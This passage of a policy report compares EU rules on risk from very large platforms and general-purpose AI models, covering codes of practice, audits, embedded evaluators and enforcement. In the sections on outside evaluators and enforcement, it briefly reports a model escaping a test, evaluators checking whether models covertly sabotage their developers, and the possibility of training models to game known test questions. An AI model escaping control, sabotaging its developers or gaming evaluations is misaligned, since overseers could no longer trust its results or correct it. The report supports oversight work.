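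Williams and colleagues would change the rules to first require developers to reduce the risks of later modification, adding duties for modifiers only where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Meyers and colleagues would require everyone in the chain to share the information that others need after release. Amazon and Microsoft, which offer other companies' models through their clouds, supported the project by Meyers and colleagues, though the researchers alone are responsible for its conclusions. The two proposals are compatible, but information sharing is probably more urgent, because a regulator that never hears about incidents cannot tell which modifiers need duties.

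### What changes when anyone can download the model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still test it thoroughly beforehand. What it loses is control afterwards.

| | Model available only through the developer's interface | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Yes | Yes |
| See what people ask it | Often | Only in the developer's own products |
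| Block a user | Yes | No |
| Correct a flaw | Yes, for everyone | Only in a new version, which people may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | No, because existing copies remain |

Article 53 exempts open-source developers from much of the documentation, but the exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. The AI Code also covers open-weight models, and requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how the signatory releases the model. Since people can remove most current safeguards cheaply, a developer of an open-weight model should assume that somebody will, and ask whether the model would be acceptable if it refused nothing. The biology trial with 153 novices tested models in roughly this condition.

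The developer also needs a wider safety margin, because it cannot restrict access if people later make the model more capable. The AI Code lists recalling a model among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but the developer cannot do this once thousands of people have copied the file.

As one precaution, the AI Code suggests offering the model through an interface first and publishing the weights later. The developer can then correct problems that appear in the first few months. But this trial period would reveal little about what people will do once they can fine-tune the model without supervision.

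Open weights have an advantage for companies that modify a model in good faith. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company with the weights may be better able to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes through an interface. The biotechnology company could examine the model directly and compare its refusals before and after training, if it thought to do so and had the staff.

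Malicious users benefit more from openly available models, because no developer can watch them or close their accounts. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency reported in late 2026 often involved such models. Their developers can do nothing about the copies already in use, but they can take such attacks into account before publishing the weights of a more capable model.

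## What legal weight do the codes carry, and what if a company refuses to sign?

The AI Code's rules on safety frameworks, deadlines and open weights apply only to companies that have signed it. The DSA also leaves much of its detail to voluntary codes. Under either law, a company may refuse to sign a code, but it must then meet the underlying legal duty in another way.

### How a code works under the DSA

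Suppose scam adverts spread across several very large platforms. Under Article 45 of the DSA and the provisions connected with it, a code on the subject would work like this:

1. The Commission invites the platforms' providers to draw up a code, and may also invite national authorities, campaign groups and others with an interest.
2. Each provider decides whether to join.
3. Providers that join commit to specific measures, such as checking every advertiser's identity, and report their results against agreed indicators.
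4. A provider can count its participation as one of its mitigation measures under Article 35.
5. The provider's yearly auditor checks whether it has kept its commitments. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, also monitor the code and publish their conclusions.

Under Recital 104, if a provider declines the Commission's invitation to join a code without a proper explanation, the Commission may take the refusal into account when deciding whether the provider has infringed the DSA. Refusing is not an infringement in itself, and a provider with a good reason, such as carrying no adverts, should face little risk. Under the same recital, a provider that follows a code does not automatically count as complying with the DSA.

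A code can also be part of the remedy after a breach. Under Article 75, a provider that has infringed the DSA must submit an action plan, which may include a commitment to join a relevant code.

Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, argues that the DSA makes its codes binding in practice for very large platforms. Joining a code is perhaps the easiest way for a platform to show that it is reducing a risk, and Articles 34 and 35 are vague enough for the Commission to treat a refusal as a sign of non-compliance. Böswald (2025), in *Soft Law, Hard Risks?*, a brief for the think tank interface, also questions whether such codes are truly voluntary, but warns that without better monitoring they may remain "performative". Both concerns may be valid, since a platform may feel obliged to join a code and then do very little. The audits required by Article 37 cover codes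 on systemic risk and online advertising, but not codes on access for disabled people.

### Does the AI Code give a presumption of conformity?

Article 55(2) of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gives the provider of a systemic-risk model three ways to show that it meets its duties. It can rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once that standard exists, the provider can follow it. The third way is to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

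The legal text is clear that signing the AI Code does not bring a presumption of conformity, though commentators disagree about this. A company with this presumption counts as complying unless the regulator shows otherwise. Article 55(2) grants it only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, as does Recital 117. In the preamble to the 2026 Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council add that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

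The difference would matter if a signatory carried out every measure in the AI Code but missed a danger that other developers had found. If the company had followed a harmonised standard on risk assessment, the Commission would first have to overcome the presumption that it had complied. With a code, the Commission can directly examine whether the company's assessment was good enough under Article 55. The company would still have a respectable defence, because the Commission has called the AI Code adequate.

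The Commission confirmed the AI Code on 1 August 2025, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. It did not also approve the code by implementing act, a binding decision that it adopts under the member states' supervision. Article 56 of the AI Act originally allowed such an approval, which would have given a code "general validity within the Union", but the Act never explained what this would mean for a company that had not signed. The Omnibus deleted the power in July 2026, on the ground that a code's legal effect is too limited to need formal approval.

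The Omnibus also changed who decides whether a code is adequate. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, used to decide together. Now the Commission decides alone, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

Even after the amendment, Article 55(2) requires providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code to demonstrate other means of compliance. Read literally, this would now cover every provider, since the Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act. Legislators clearly did not intend to make signing pointless, because the Omnibus's preamble states that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The preamble cites Article 54(2) as a basis for this, but the reference should almost certainly be to Article 55(2), since Article 54 is about providers' representatives in the EU.

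### What the Commission promises signatories

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the AI Code. It also promises them "increased trust" and may reduce a fine to reflect the commitments a company has carried out, though signing alone would not earn a reduction.

Providers that don't sign the AI Code must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the law. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, which makes the Code a reference point even for companies that reject it. For example, a company that protected its model only against weaker attackers than the Code's security goal assumes would have to explain why that was enough. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, because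 the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

The European Commission also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented all their commitments as acting in good faith. This had limited value because the Commission could not yet impose fines, but it may still protect signatories from later fines for lapses during that year.

All these promises concern how the Commission will use its discretion, and it can still investigate a signatory. Signatories give up little freedom in return, because they can withdraw their signatures at any time.

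The AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA's Recital 104, so a refusal to sign, even an unexplained one, does not count as evidence of an infringement. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration nevertheless accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation is exaggerated, but the extra paperwork for companies that refuse does put some pressure on them to sign.

### Who has signed the AI Code?

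As of September 2026, the official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) named 21 companies that had signed the whole AI Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

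The number of signatures is a poor measure of the safety chapter's coverage, because many of the smaller signatories probably have no systemic-risk model. Most of the leading Western developers have signed, but most of the best-known developers of downloadable models have not. That gap is important because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Signatories have also set up a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to encourage consistent application of the AI Code. The taskforce gives them a regular place to discuss what the Code's vaguer commitments mean.

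### The companies that refused

Twitter, now X, left the Disinformation Code in May 2023. The code dates from 2018, and its signatories had strengthened it in 2022, aiming to make it a DSA code. EU officials announced the departure, and the company gave no detailed public explanation. Griffin notes that Elon Musk had fired most of the company's legal and policy staff after buying it, and that observers already doubted its willingness and ability to comply with EU law.

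Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, replied that X's "actions and compliance with EU law will be scrutinised vigorously and urgently". Griffin takes this as confirmation that the Commission is willing to treat non-compliance with a voluntary code as a breach of Article 35. But Jourová promised only scrutiny, which a company can face without having broken the law.

In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X. One question was whether Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that X used in place of the code's measures, worked well enough against manipulation. The Commission might well have opened a case even if X had stayed in the code, so the timing does not show that leaving led to the proceedings.

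Google raised a narrower objection in January 2025, when it told the Commission that it would drop the Disinformation Code's fact-checking commitments before the code came under the DSA. It considered fact-checks in search results and YouTube videos neither appropriate nor effective for its services. Other large platforms also signed up to fewer measures than in 2022.

The Commission and the Board recognised the code anyway. The signatories had requested recognition in October 2024, according to *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025). Recognition took effect in July 2025, and auditors now have to check the remaining commitments. Because auditors could report breaches, platforms had a strong reason to first drop any commitment they did not expect to keep. The cuts may therefore have removed some commitments that platforms were not keeping, but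 the code also lost measures that might have reduced disinformation.

Meta refused to sign the AI Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint is fair about some details, such as risk tiers and safety margins, which Article 55 does not mention. But under Article 56, codes are meant to cover how providers assess and manage risk. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company without a code has only the few general sentences of Article 55 to follow.

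Meta can still sell AI in the EU if it can show other adequate means of compliance, and it is still in contact with the Commission. In November 2026 the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it about the upcoming EU release of an AI agent called Muse, according to Κωστάκη's (2026) Cyprus News Agency report, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*.

xAI accepted the part of the AI Code that concerns systemic risk and rejected the rest. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI as supporting the promotion of AI safety but calling the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". xAI now has to prove by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

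The legal basis for xAI's choice to sign only for the systemic-risk duties is weak. Article 56(7) lets a provider without a systemic-risk model limit its signature to the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, but does not mention the reverse. The Commission permits it anyway. If it did not, xAI would probably not sign at all, and nobody has much reason to challenge the arrangement in court.

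These cases suggest that Griffin slightly overstates how binding the DSA codes are. Large companies have left a code or dropped the parts they disliked, and the Commission still had to examine whether their services complied with the law itself.

### Who wrote the codes?

The companies had much more control over the Disinformation Code than over the AI Code.

| | Disinformation Code (2022 version) | AI Code |
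|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Platforms, advertising firms and other signatories, following Commission guidance | 13 independent experts whom the AI Office appointed |
| Consultation | Negotiations among the participants | Nearly 1,000 people at the opening meeting, then comments on three drafts |
| Scope | Disinformation | All the main duties of general-purpose model providers |
| What a company can leave out | Individual commitments | Whole chapters |

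Griffin describes the DSA as requiring private actors to "hold the pen" when they draw up a code, even if the Commission influences what it says. The Commission's 2021 guidance considerably influenced the Disinformation Code by setting out what a stronger version should contain. But the companies still had to negotiate the text and then choose their commitments.

The experts who drafted the AI Code could include a measure even if every company opposed it. They also had very little time, because the AI Act required it to be ready by 2 May 2025, about seven months after the opening meeting. They finished it on 10 July.

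Model providers still had better access than most participants. They met the experts in separate workshops, while others mostly had to comment in writing or compete for a few speaking slots in large online meetings. Article 56(3) partly supports this difference in treatment, because it allows the AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, whereas campaign groups and academics "may support the process". Providers know their models best, but they also have the strongest interest in keeping the duties light.

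### Does the power to refuse weaken a code?

A code that no company signs is of little use, so its drafters have a reason to avoid measures that would drive away the largest companies. Griffin expects the interests of very large platforms to dominate negotiations over DSA codes. Platforms' conduct under the Disinformation Code supports this concern, because they reduced their commitments just as the code was about to gain legal weight.

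The evidence on the AI Code is more mixed. Its drafters presumably kept some measures that large developers disliked, since Meta refused to sign and xAI did not accept the copyright chapter. Google signed despite warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. But the drafters may also have left out stricter measures because they expected companies to refuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell which ones. Their reluctance to require every provider to assess discrimination might be an example, though they also had a legal argument for it, based on the definition of systemic risk.

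Companies can leave out only whole chapters of the AI Code, which gives them less room to weaken it by signing selectively. A developer that rejects the rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk, for instance, cannot claim to follow the safety chapter and would have to give up all of that chapter's benefits.

The legal duty behind the code also limits what a company gains by refusing to sign. If a developer rejects the AI Code because it doesn't want to plan safeguards before its model becomes more dangerous, Article 55 still requires it to assess and mitigate the risk, and the Commission can ask how it will do so without such a plan. If the Commission insists on an equally good alternative, refusing only makes the developer's compliance harder to explain. The developer would gain more if the Commission accepted something much weaker, but the companies that signed would then question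 their decision.

The AI Office must review the AI Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office will then invite signatories to sign any updated text. A company could decline if it disliked a change, such as a requirement to do more testing for loss of control. Since the Omnibus, the Commission can no longer respond by giving the new version general validity.

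The Commission may have other ways to set detailed, binding rules. Article 56(9) lets it adopt common rules for all providers if a code is inadequate. But the sentence granting this power begins "If, by 2 August 2025", so a company could argue that the power has lapsed. The Commission can also request a harmonised standard and, if the standards bodies fail to deliver a satisfactory one in time, adopt its own specifications. That would probably take years. Until then, the AI Code's influence on companies that refuse to sign it will depend mostly on how good the Commission requires their alternative way of complying to be.

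## Who checks a company's assessment, and who may read it?

Very large platforms must have a yearly outside audit and publish the result, while the AI Act does not require providers of systemic-risk models to have an audit or publish a risk report. The AI Code partly makes up for this with outside testing, which signatories can sometimes skip, and with reports to the AI Office.

### How a DSA audit works

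The platform chooses its auditor and pays the bill, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. Article 37 limits the conflict with conditions much like those for financial auditors. The auditor:

- must not have sold the platform other services connected with the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must not sell it any for 12 months afterwards
- may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row
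- may not accept a fee that depends on the result
- must have proven expertise in risk management and the technical skill to do the work

A strict auditor can still lose the client, since the platform is free to hire another firm the following year.

The audit covers far more than systemic risk. For example, the auditor checks whether users can appeal when the platform deletes a post, whether the public archive of adverts works, and whether the platform has kept its promises under any DSA code it has joined. The platform must give the auditor access to its premises and all relevant data, and must answer the auditor's questions. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion on some point, the auditor must explain why in the report.

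Detailed rules that the Commission adopted in October 2023 require the auditor to reach a separate conclusion on each duty. A single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a negative opinion can mean that a platform ignored a grave risk, or only that its advertising archive lacked some details.

An auditor reviews a platform's assessment of risks to children rather than repeating it. The auditor checks how the platform identified the risks, what data it used, whether it considered its recommender system, and whether its measures fit the risks it found. The auditor may also test the software, for instance by posing as 13-year-old users. How thoroughly auditors do this in practice is disputed.

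### What the AI Code asks for instead

Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing but does not specify who should do it. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", so a provider can apparently comply by using only its own staff.

Appendix 3.5 of the AI Code goes further. As Samwald and colleagues wrote it, a signatory must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

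1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.
2. The signatory looked for evaluators early and notified promptly those it identified, but could not appoint a qualified one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

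Evaluators are qualified if they know the field, have experience testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. To be independent, they must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and the signatory must not unduly influence their conclusions.

The first exception mostly helps signatories that release cheaper or smaller versions of a model. A signatory cannot use it for the risk of cyberattacks when a new flagship model is better at hacking than its predecessor, because the new model's benchmark scores will be higher. But the signatory makes this comparison itself, and an outside evaluator would be well placed to point out anything it had overlooked.

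The second exception exists because few organisations can do this work. Four weeks is a long time for a company that releases a model every six weeks, so it will need standing arrangements with evaluators if it wants outside testing. A company could also avoid outside testing by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Code guards against this by requiring signatories to give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and to justify any lack of outside testing in their model reports. The AI Office can challenge that justification, but the model may already be on sale by then.

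After release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not take legal action against evaluators who follow its disclosure policy. That policy may not normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days (about six weeks), except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

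| | DSA audit | Outside evaluation under Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must accept it | Every very large platform | Signatories of the AI Code, with two exceptions |
| Main question | Has the company met its legal duties? | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? |
| When | Every year | Before release |
| Who chooses the outsider | The platform | The signatory |
| Result | A formal opinion on every duty | Test results for particular risks |

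The Code's nearest equivalent to a compliance audit is internal. A signatory must make someone, such as its head of internal audit, responsible for checking its risk management, but it has to bring in outsiders for this only "as appropriate".

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let some evaluators work inside the company, though the AI Code does not require it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this access. Evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release, too late to catch anything like the escape that reached Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model that its staff are running, and nobody can test those procedures by questioning the finished model.

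In September both companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), they have desks and equipment at the company and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

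OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
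- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI to monitor and correct training runs.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) comments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but it is not much of a check on OpenAI.

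The terms of three of the arrangements are fairly clear. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests |
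| Who may redact | Anthropic, within preset categories that it interprets | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto for Anthropic | Employees' statements need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

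OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo and Transluce have kept the right to tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish which requests for more access OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce acknowledges that these terms fall short of employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation. That would discourage many people from raising a concern. OpenAI replied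 that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on Apollo's access might leave it unable to reach a definitive finding. The limits would matter little if Apollo caught a model sabotaging its developers' work, but if it found nothing, it could not rule out sabotage in the records it did not see.

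### Are these evaluators independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

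The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but a bank cannot remove examiners whose report it dislikes. A platform that drops its DSA auditor has to find another. The AI Act would not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from ending these arrangements altogether.

Who pays the evaluator is a separate problem. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but concedes that money from a shared pool or from governments would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Under the DSA, companies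 also pay their own auditors, but the rules on fees and other services at least apply to every auditor. The AI Code's ban on financial dependence is vaguer, and a firm as large as Accenture could probably accept a big contract from Anthropic without becoming financially dependent on it.

METR's published work suggests that Gyges overstates the group's lack of independence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concerns the danger that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it also thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, an inconvenient finding for the company.

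### What the redactions removed

METR could reach that view because it had read a private version of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private one, its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

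The public statement was technically true, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was confident it was below a threshold that it might already have crossed. Only someone with the private version could have noticed the difference.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas for METR's embedded staff it announced narrower, preset categories. METR could disclose that redactions had been made, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's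 interpretation of it.

Outside reviewers can also check the redactions. When Anthropic published a report in early 2026 on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged whether the deletions and Anthropic's reasons for them were acceptable. After also reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version.

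### What the public can read

When a platform publishes its risk and audit reports under Article 42 of the DSA, it may remove information only on four grounds, namely that publication might:

- reveal confidential information about the company or its users
- create significant weaknesses in the security of the service
- undermine public security
- harm users

The platform must explain each removal to the Commission and the national regulator when it sends them the complete reports. Confidentiality is the loosest ground for removal, because a company can call a great deal of information confidential, but the regulators can at least see what it cut.

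A signatory of the AI Code sends its model report to the AI Office, which must keep the contents confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. The signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, and the signatory may leave out commercial secrets and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

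The Code does not explain when publication is necessary. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use. Hospitals cannot prepare for this unless somebody tells them, so a published summary seems necessary. If a model might instead resist its developer's control, the company could argue that only it and the AI Office can act on the risk, so the public does not need to know. Outside researchers would disagree, since they might find a mistake in the assessment, but the company first decides whether publication is necessary.

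In practice, leading developers publish much more. With most major models they release a system card, which describes the tests they ran, the results and the safeguards. The card for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, includes Apollo Research's assessment of how prone the model was to deception and sabotage. Companies also publish their safety frameworks, so readers can compare the test results with the thresholds the company set in advance.

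System cards are in some ways more useful than DSA reports. They usually appear with the model rather than months later, and they contain figures that another laboratory can try to reproduce. But the company decides what to include. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it includes outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant".

California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes some of this openness a legal duty. Large developers must publish their frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. People in Europe may therefore learn more about a model's dangers from disclosures required by California than from those required by the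 AI Act. The Californian law covers only catastrophic risks, however, so it does not require developers to disclose whether a model discriminates against job applicants.

### Should the evidence be public?

Some evidence is plainly too dangerous to publish. If testers find a sequence of questions that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, publishing the sequence would show others how to misuse the model. The developer can justify removing the questions, but not hiding the fact that the safeguards failed, at least once it has repaired them.

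Anthropic gave a different reason for its redactions in METR's assessment, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". There is a real safety argument for this, because if the danger is that AI companies will improve their models too quickly, a report on how one of them does it could make the problem worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

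Secrecy may also make companies more honest with their evaluators, because staff who expect journalists and opposing lawyers to read a report will write it more guardedly. Anthropic admitted more doubt in the private version of its August report than in the public one, which fits this argument, though one report is weak evidence. The example also shows a drawback of secrecy, since readers of the public version came away more confident than the company was. A company could avoid this and still keep its evidence private by stating its conclusions with the same confidence in both versions. Staff also have some reason to be guarded even when a report is secret, because the AI Office reads the model report and the Commission can fine the company.

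*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives three reasons to publish as much evidence as possible. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity.

1. Competitors mostly learn from one another's public documents, because private exchanges are legally and socially awkward. If one company finds a better way to monitor its models, the others need the details to copy it.
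2. Scientists outside the industry can join the discussion. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but gain much less than employees do from moving fast.
3. Readers can judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a friendly one.

The third reason is a good answer to worries about independence, because METR's social ties to AI companies would matter less if anyone could check its reasoning. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible, and notes that METR described its methods for investigating the Hugging Face incident but did not publish its prompts.

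X's risk reports under the DSA were public, so an outside scholar could point out that they never mentioned Grok. If a signatory of the AI Code made a similar omission in a model report and published no summary, only the AI Office could notice. The case for publication is strongest for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as loss of control, because more readers are more likely to find errors. It is weaker for biological weapons, since one malicious reader could do enormous harm.

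### Is an audit or a test the stronger check?

Suppose a developer concludes that its model gives beginners no significant help with making a pathogen. An auditor could confirm that the company ran every test in its framework, used qualified staff and reported the results accurately. The conclusion could still be wrong because the testers were not very good at getting answers out of the model. An outside evaluator who asked better questions could quickly show this.

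If the developer never assessed harmful manipulation, the evaluator it hired to test for biological risks would have no reason to notice. An auditor who checked each of the company's duties would find the omission quickly.

Audits have a further weakness for AI, because an auditor needs a standard to measure the company against. Cotra argues that companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. If the AI Act had copied Article 37 of the DSA, auditors would mostly have measured companies against frameworks the companies had written themselves. This would still have helped to catch broken promises, but not promises that were too weak from the start.

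EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warns that evaluators test models with inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Solaiman also points out that better surrounding software can help a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so an evaluator who tests only the model may miss what an agent built on it can do.

A good technical test is better than a DSA audit at checking whether the company is right about the danger, which is the most important question. The audit's advantage is that a platform cannot refuse it. Outside testing works best with the developers that need it least, those that want to know what is wrong with their models. Meta has not signed the AI Code, so it has no express duty to let an auditor or outside tester examine its models, although the Commission can ask it why tests by its own staff are enough.

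## How does the Commission enforce each law?

The Commission enforces the systemic-risk duties in both laws, but its DSA powers are better suited to investigating a company and its AI Act powers to investigating a product. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls the AI Act's arrangement a "hybrid enforcement model" because national authorities still supervise many other AI systems.

### What the Commission can do

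| Power | DSA, very large platforms | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes (Article 91) |
| Enter the company's premises | Yes | No express power |
| Examine the product | Can order access to databases and algorithms | Can test the model itself (Article 92) |
| Make a company's promises binding | Yes | Yes, for promises to reduce a systemic risk (Article 93) |
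| Take the product off the market | Only a temporary block, through a national regulator and court | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) |
| Maximum fine for a breach | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
| Maximum fine for misleading information | 1% | The same as for a breach |
| Daily penalties until the company complies | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | None |
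| Yearly fee for supervision | Yes | None |

The DSA's maximum fine is twice the AI Act's for the largest companies, but the AI Act allows the larger fine when turnover is below €250 million, because 6 per cent of that turnover is then less than the AI Act's €15 million. A developer with sales of €50 million could in theory owe €15 million under the AI Act, but only €3 million under the DSA. These are ceilings, and an actual fine must be proportionate.

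The AI Act is also stricter about how providers answer questions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer or for refusing access to a model, even if it proves no other breach. This power seems justified, because the AI Office often depends on what a provider tells it about a model that few outsiders have examined.

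The lack of inspections matters when the evidence the Commission needs is in a company's records. For example, testing a model will not show when managers learned that it had escaped from a test. Officials could enter the company's offices and copy the managers' messages under the DSA, but under the AI Act's rules for models they have to request the messages and rely on the threat of a fine to get all of them.

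### How would the Commission evaluate a model?

Take a provider that reports that its new model cannot break into a well-defended network. If the AI Office doubts this, an evaluation would go roughly as follows:

1. The Office requests the provider's test results, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with it about its tests and safeguards.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Office can decide to evaluate the model after consulting the member states' AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk at EU level.
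3. The Commission adopts a decision that specifies what access it needs and by when.
4. Its own staff or outside experts run the tests.
5. If the results raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of the third and fourth steps. The Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, including everything the provider's own employees can use. It can also set a minimum speed for the connection. Speed matters because a slow connection could make long tests impractical, such as the one in which GPT-6.2 Astra took many hours to break into AISI's simulated company.

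The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the tests, as far as necessary to keep them confidential. If a provider could read the questions, it could train the model to do well on them without making it any safer.

As written, the regulation provides much better access than OpenAI has given embedded assessors such as Apollo Research, because it forbids technical or other limits that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

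Finding independent experts may be harder. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with *any* model provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, work with AI companies. The rule does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to choose between experience and independence from the industry. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

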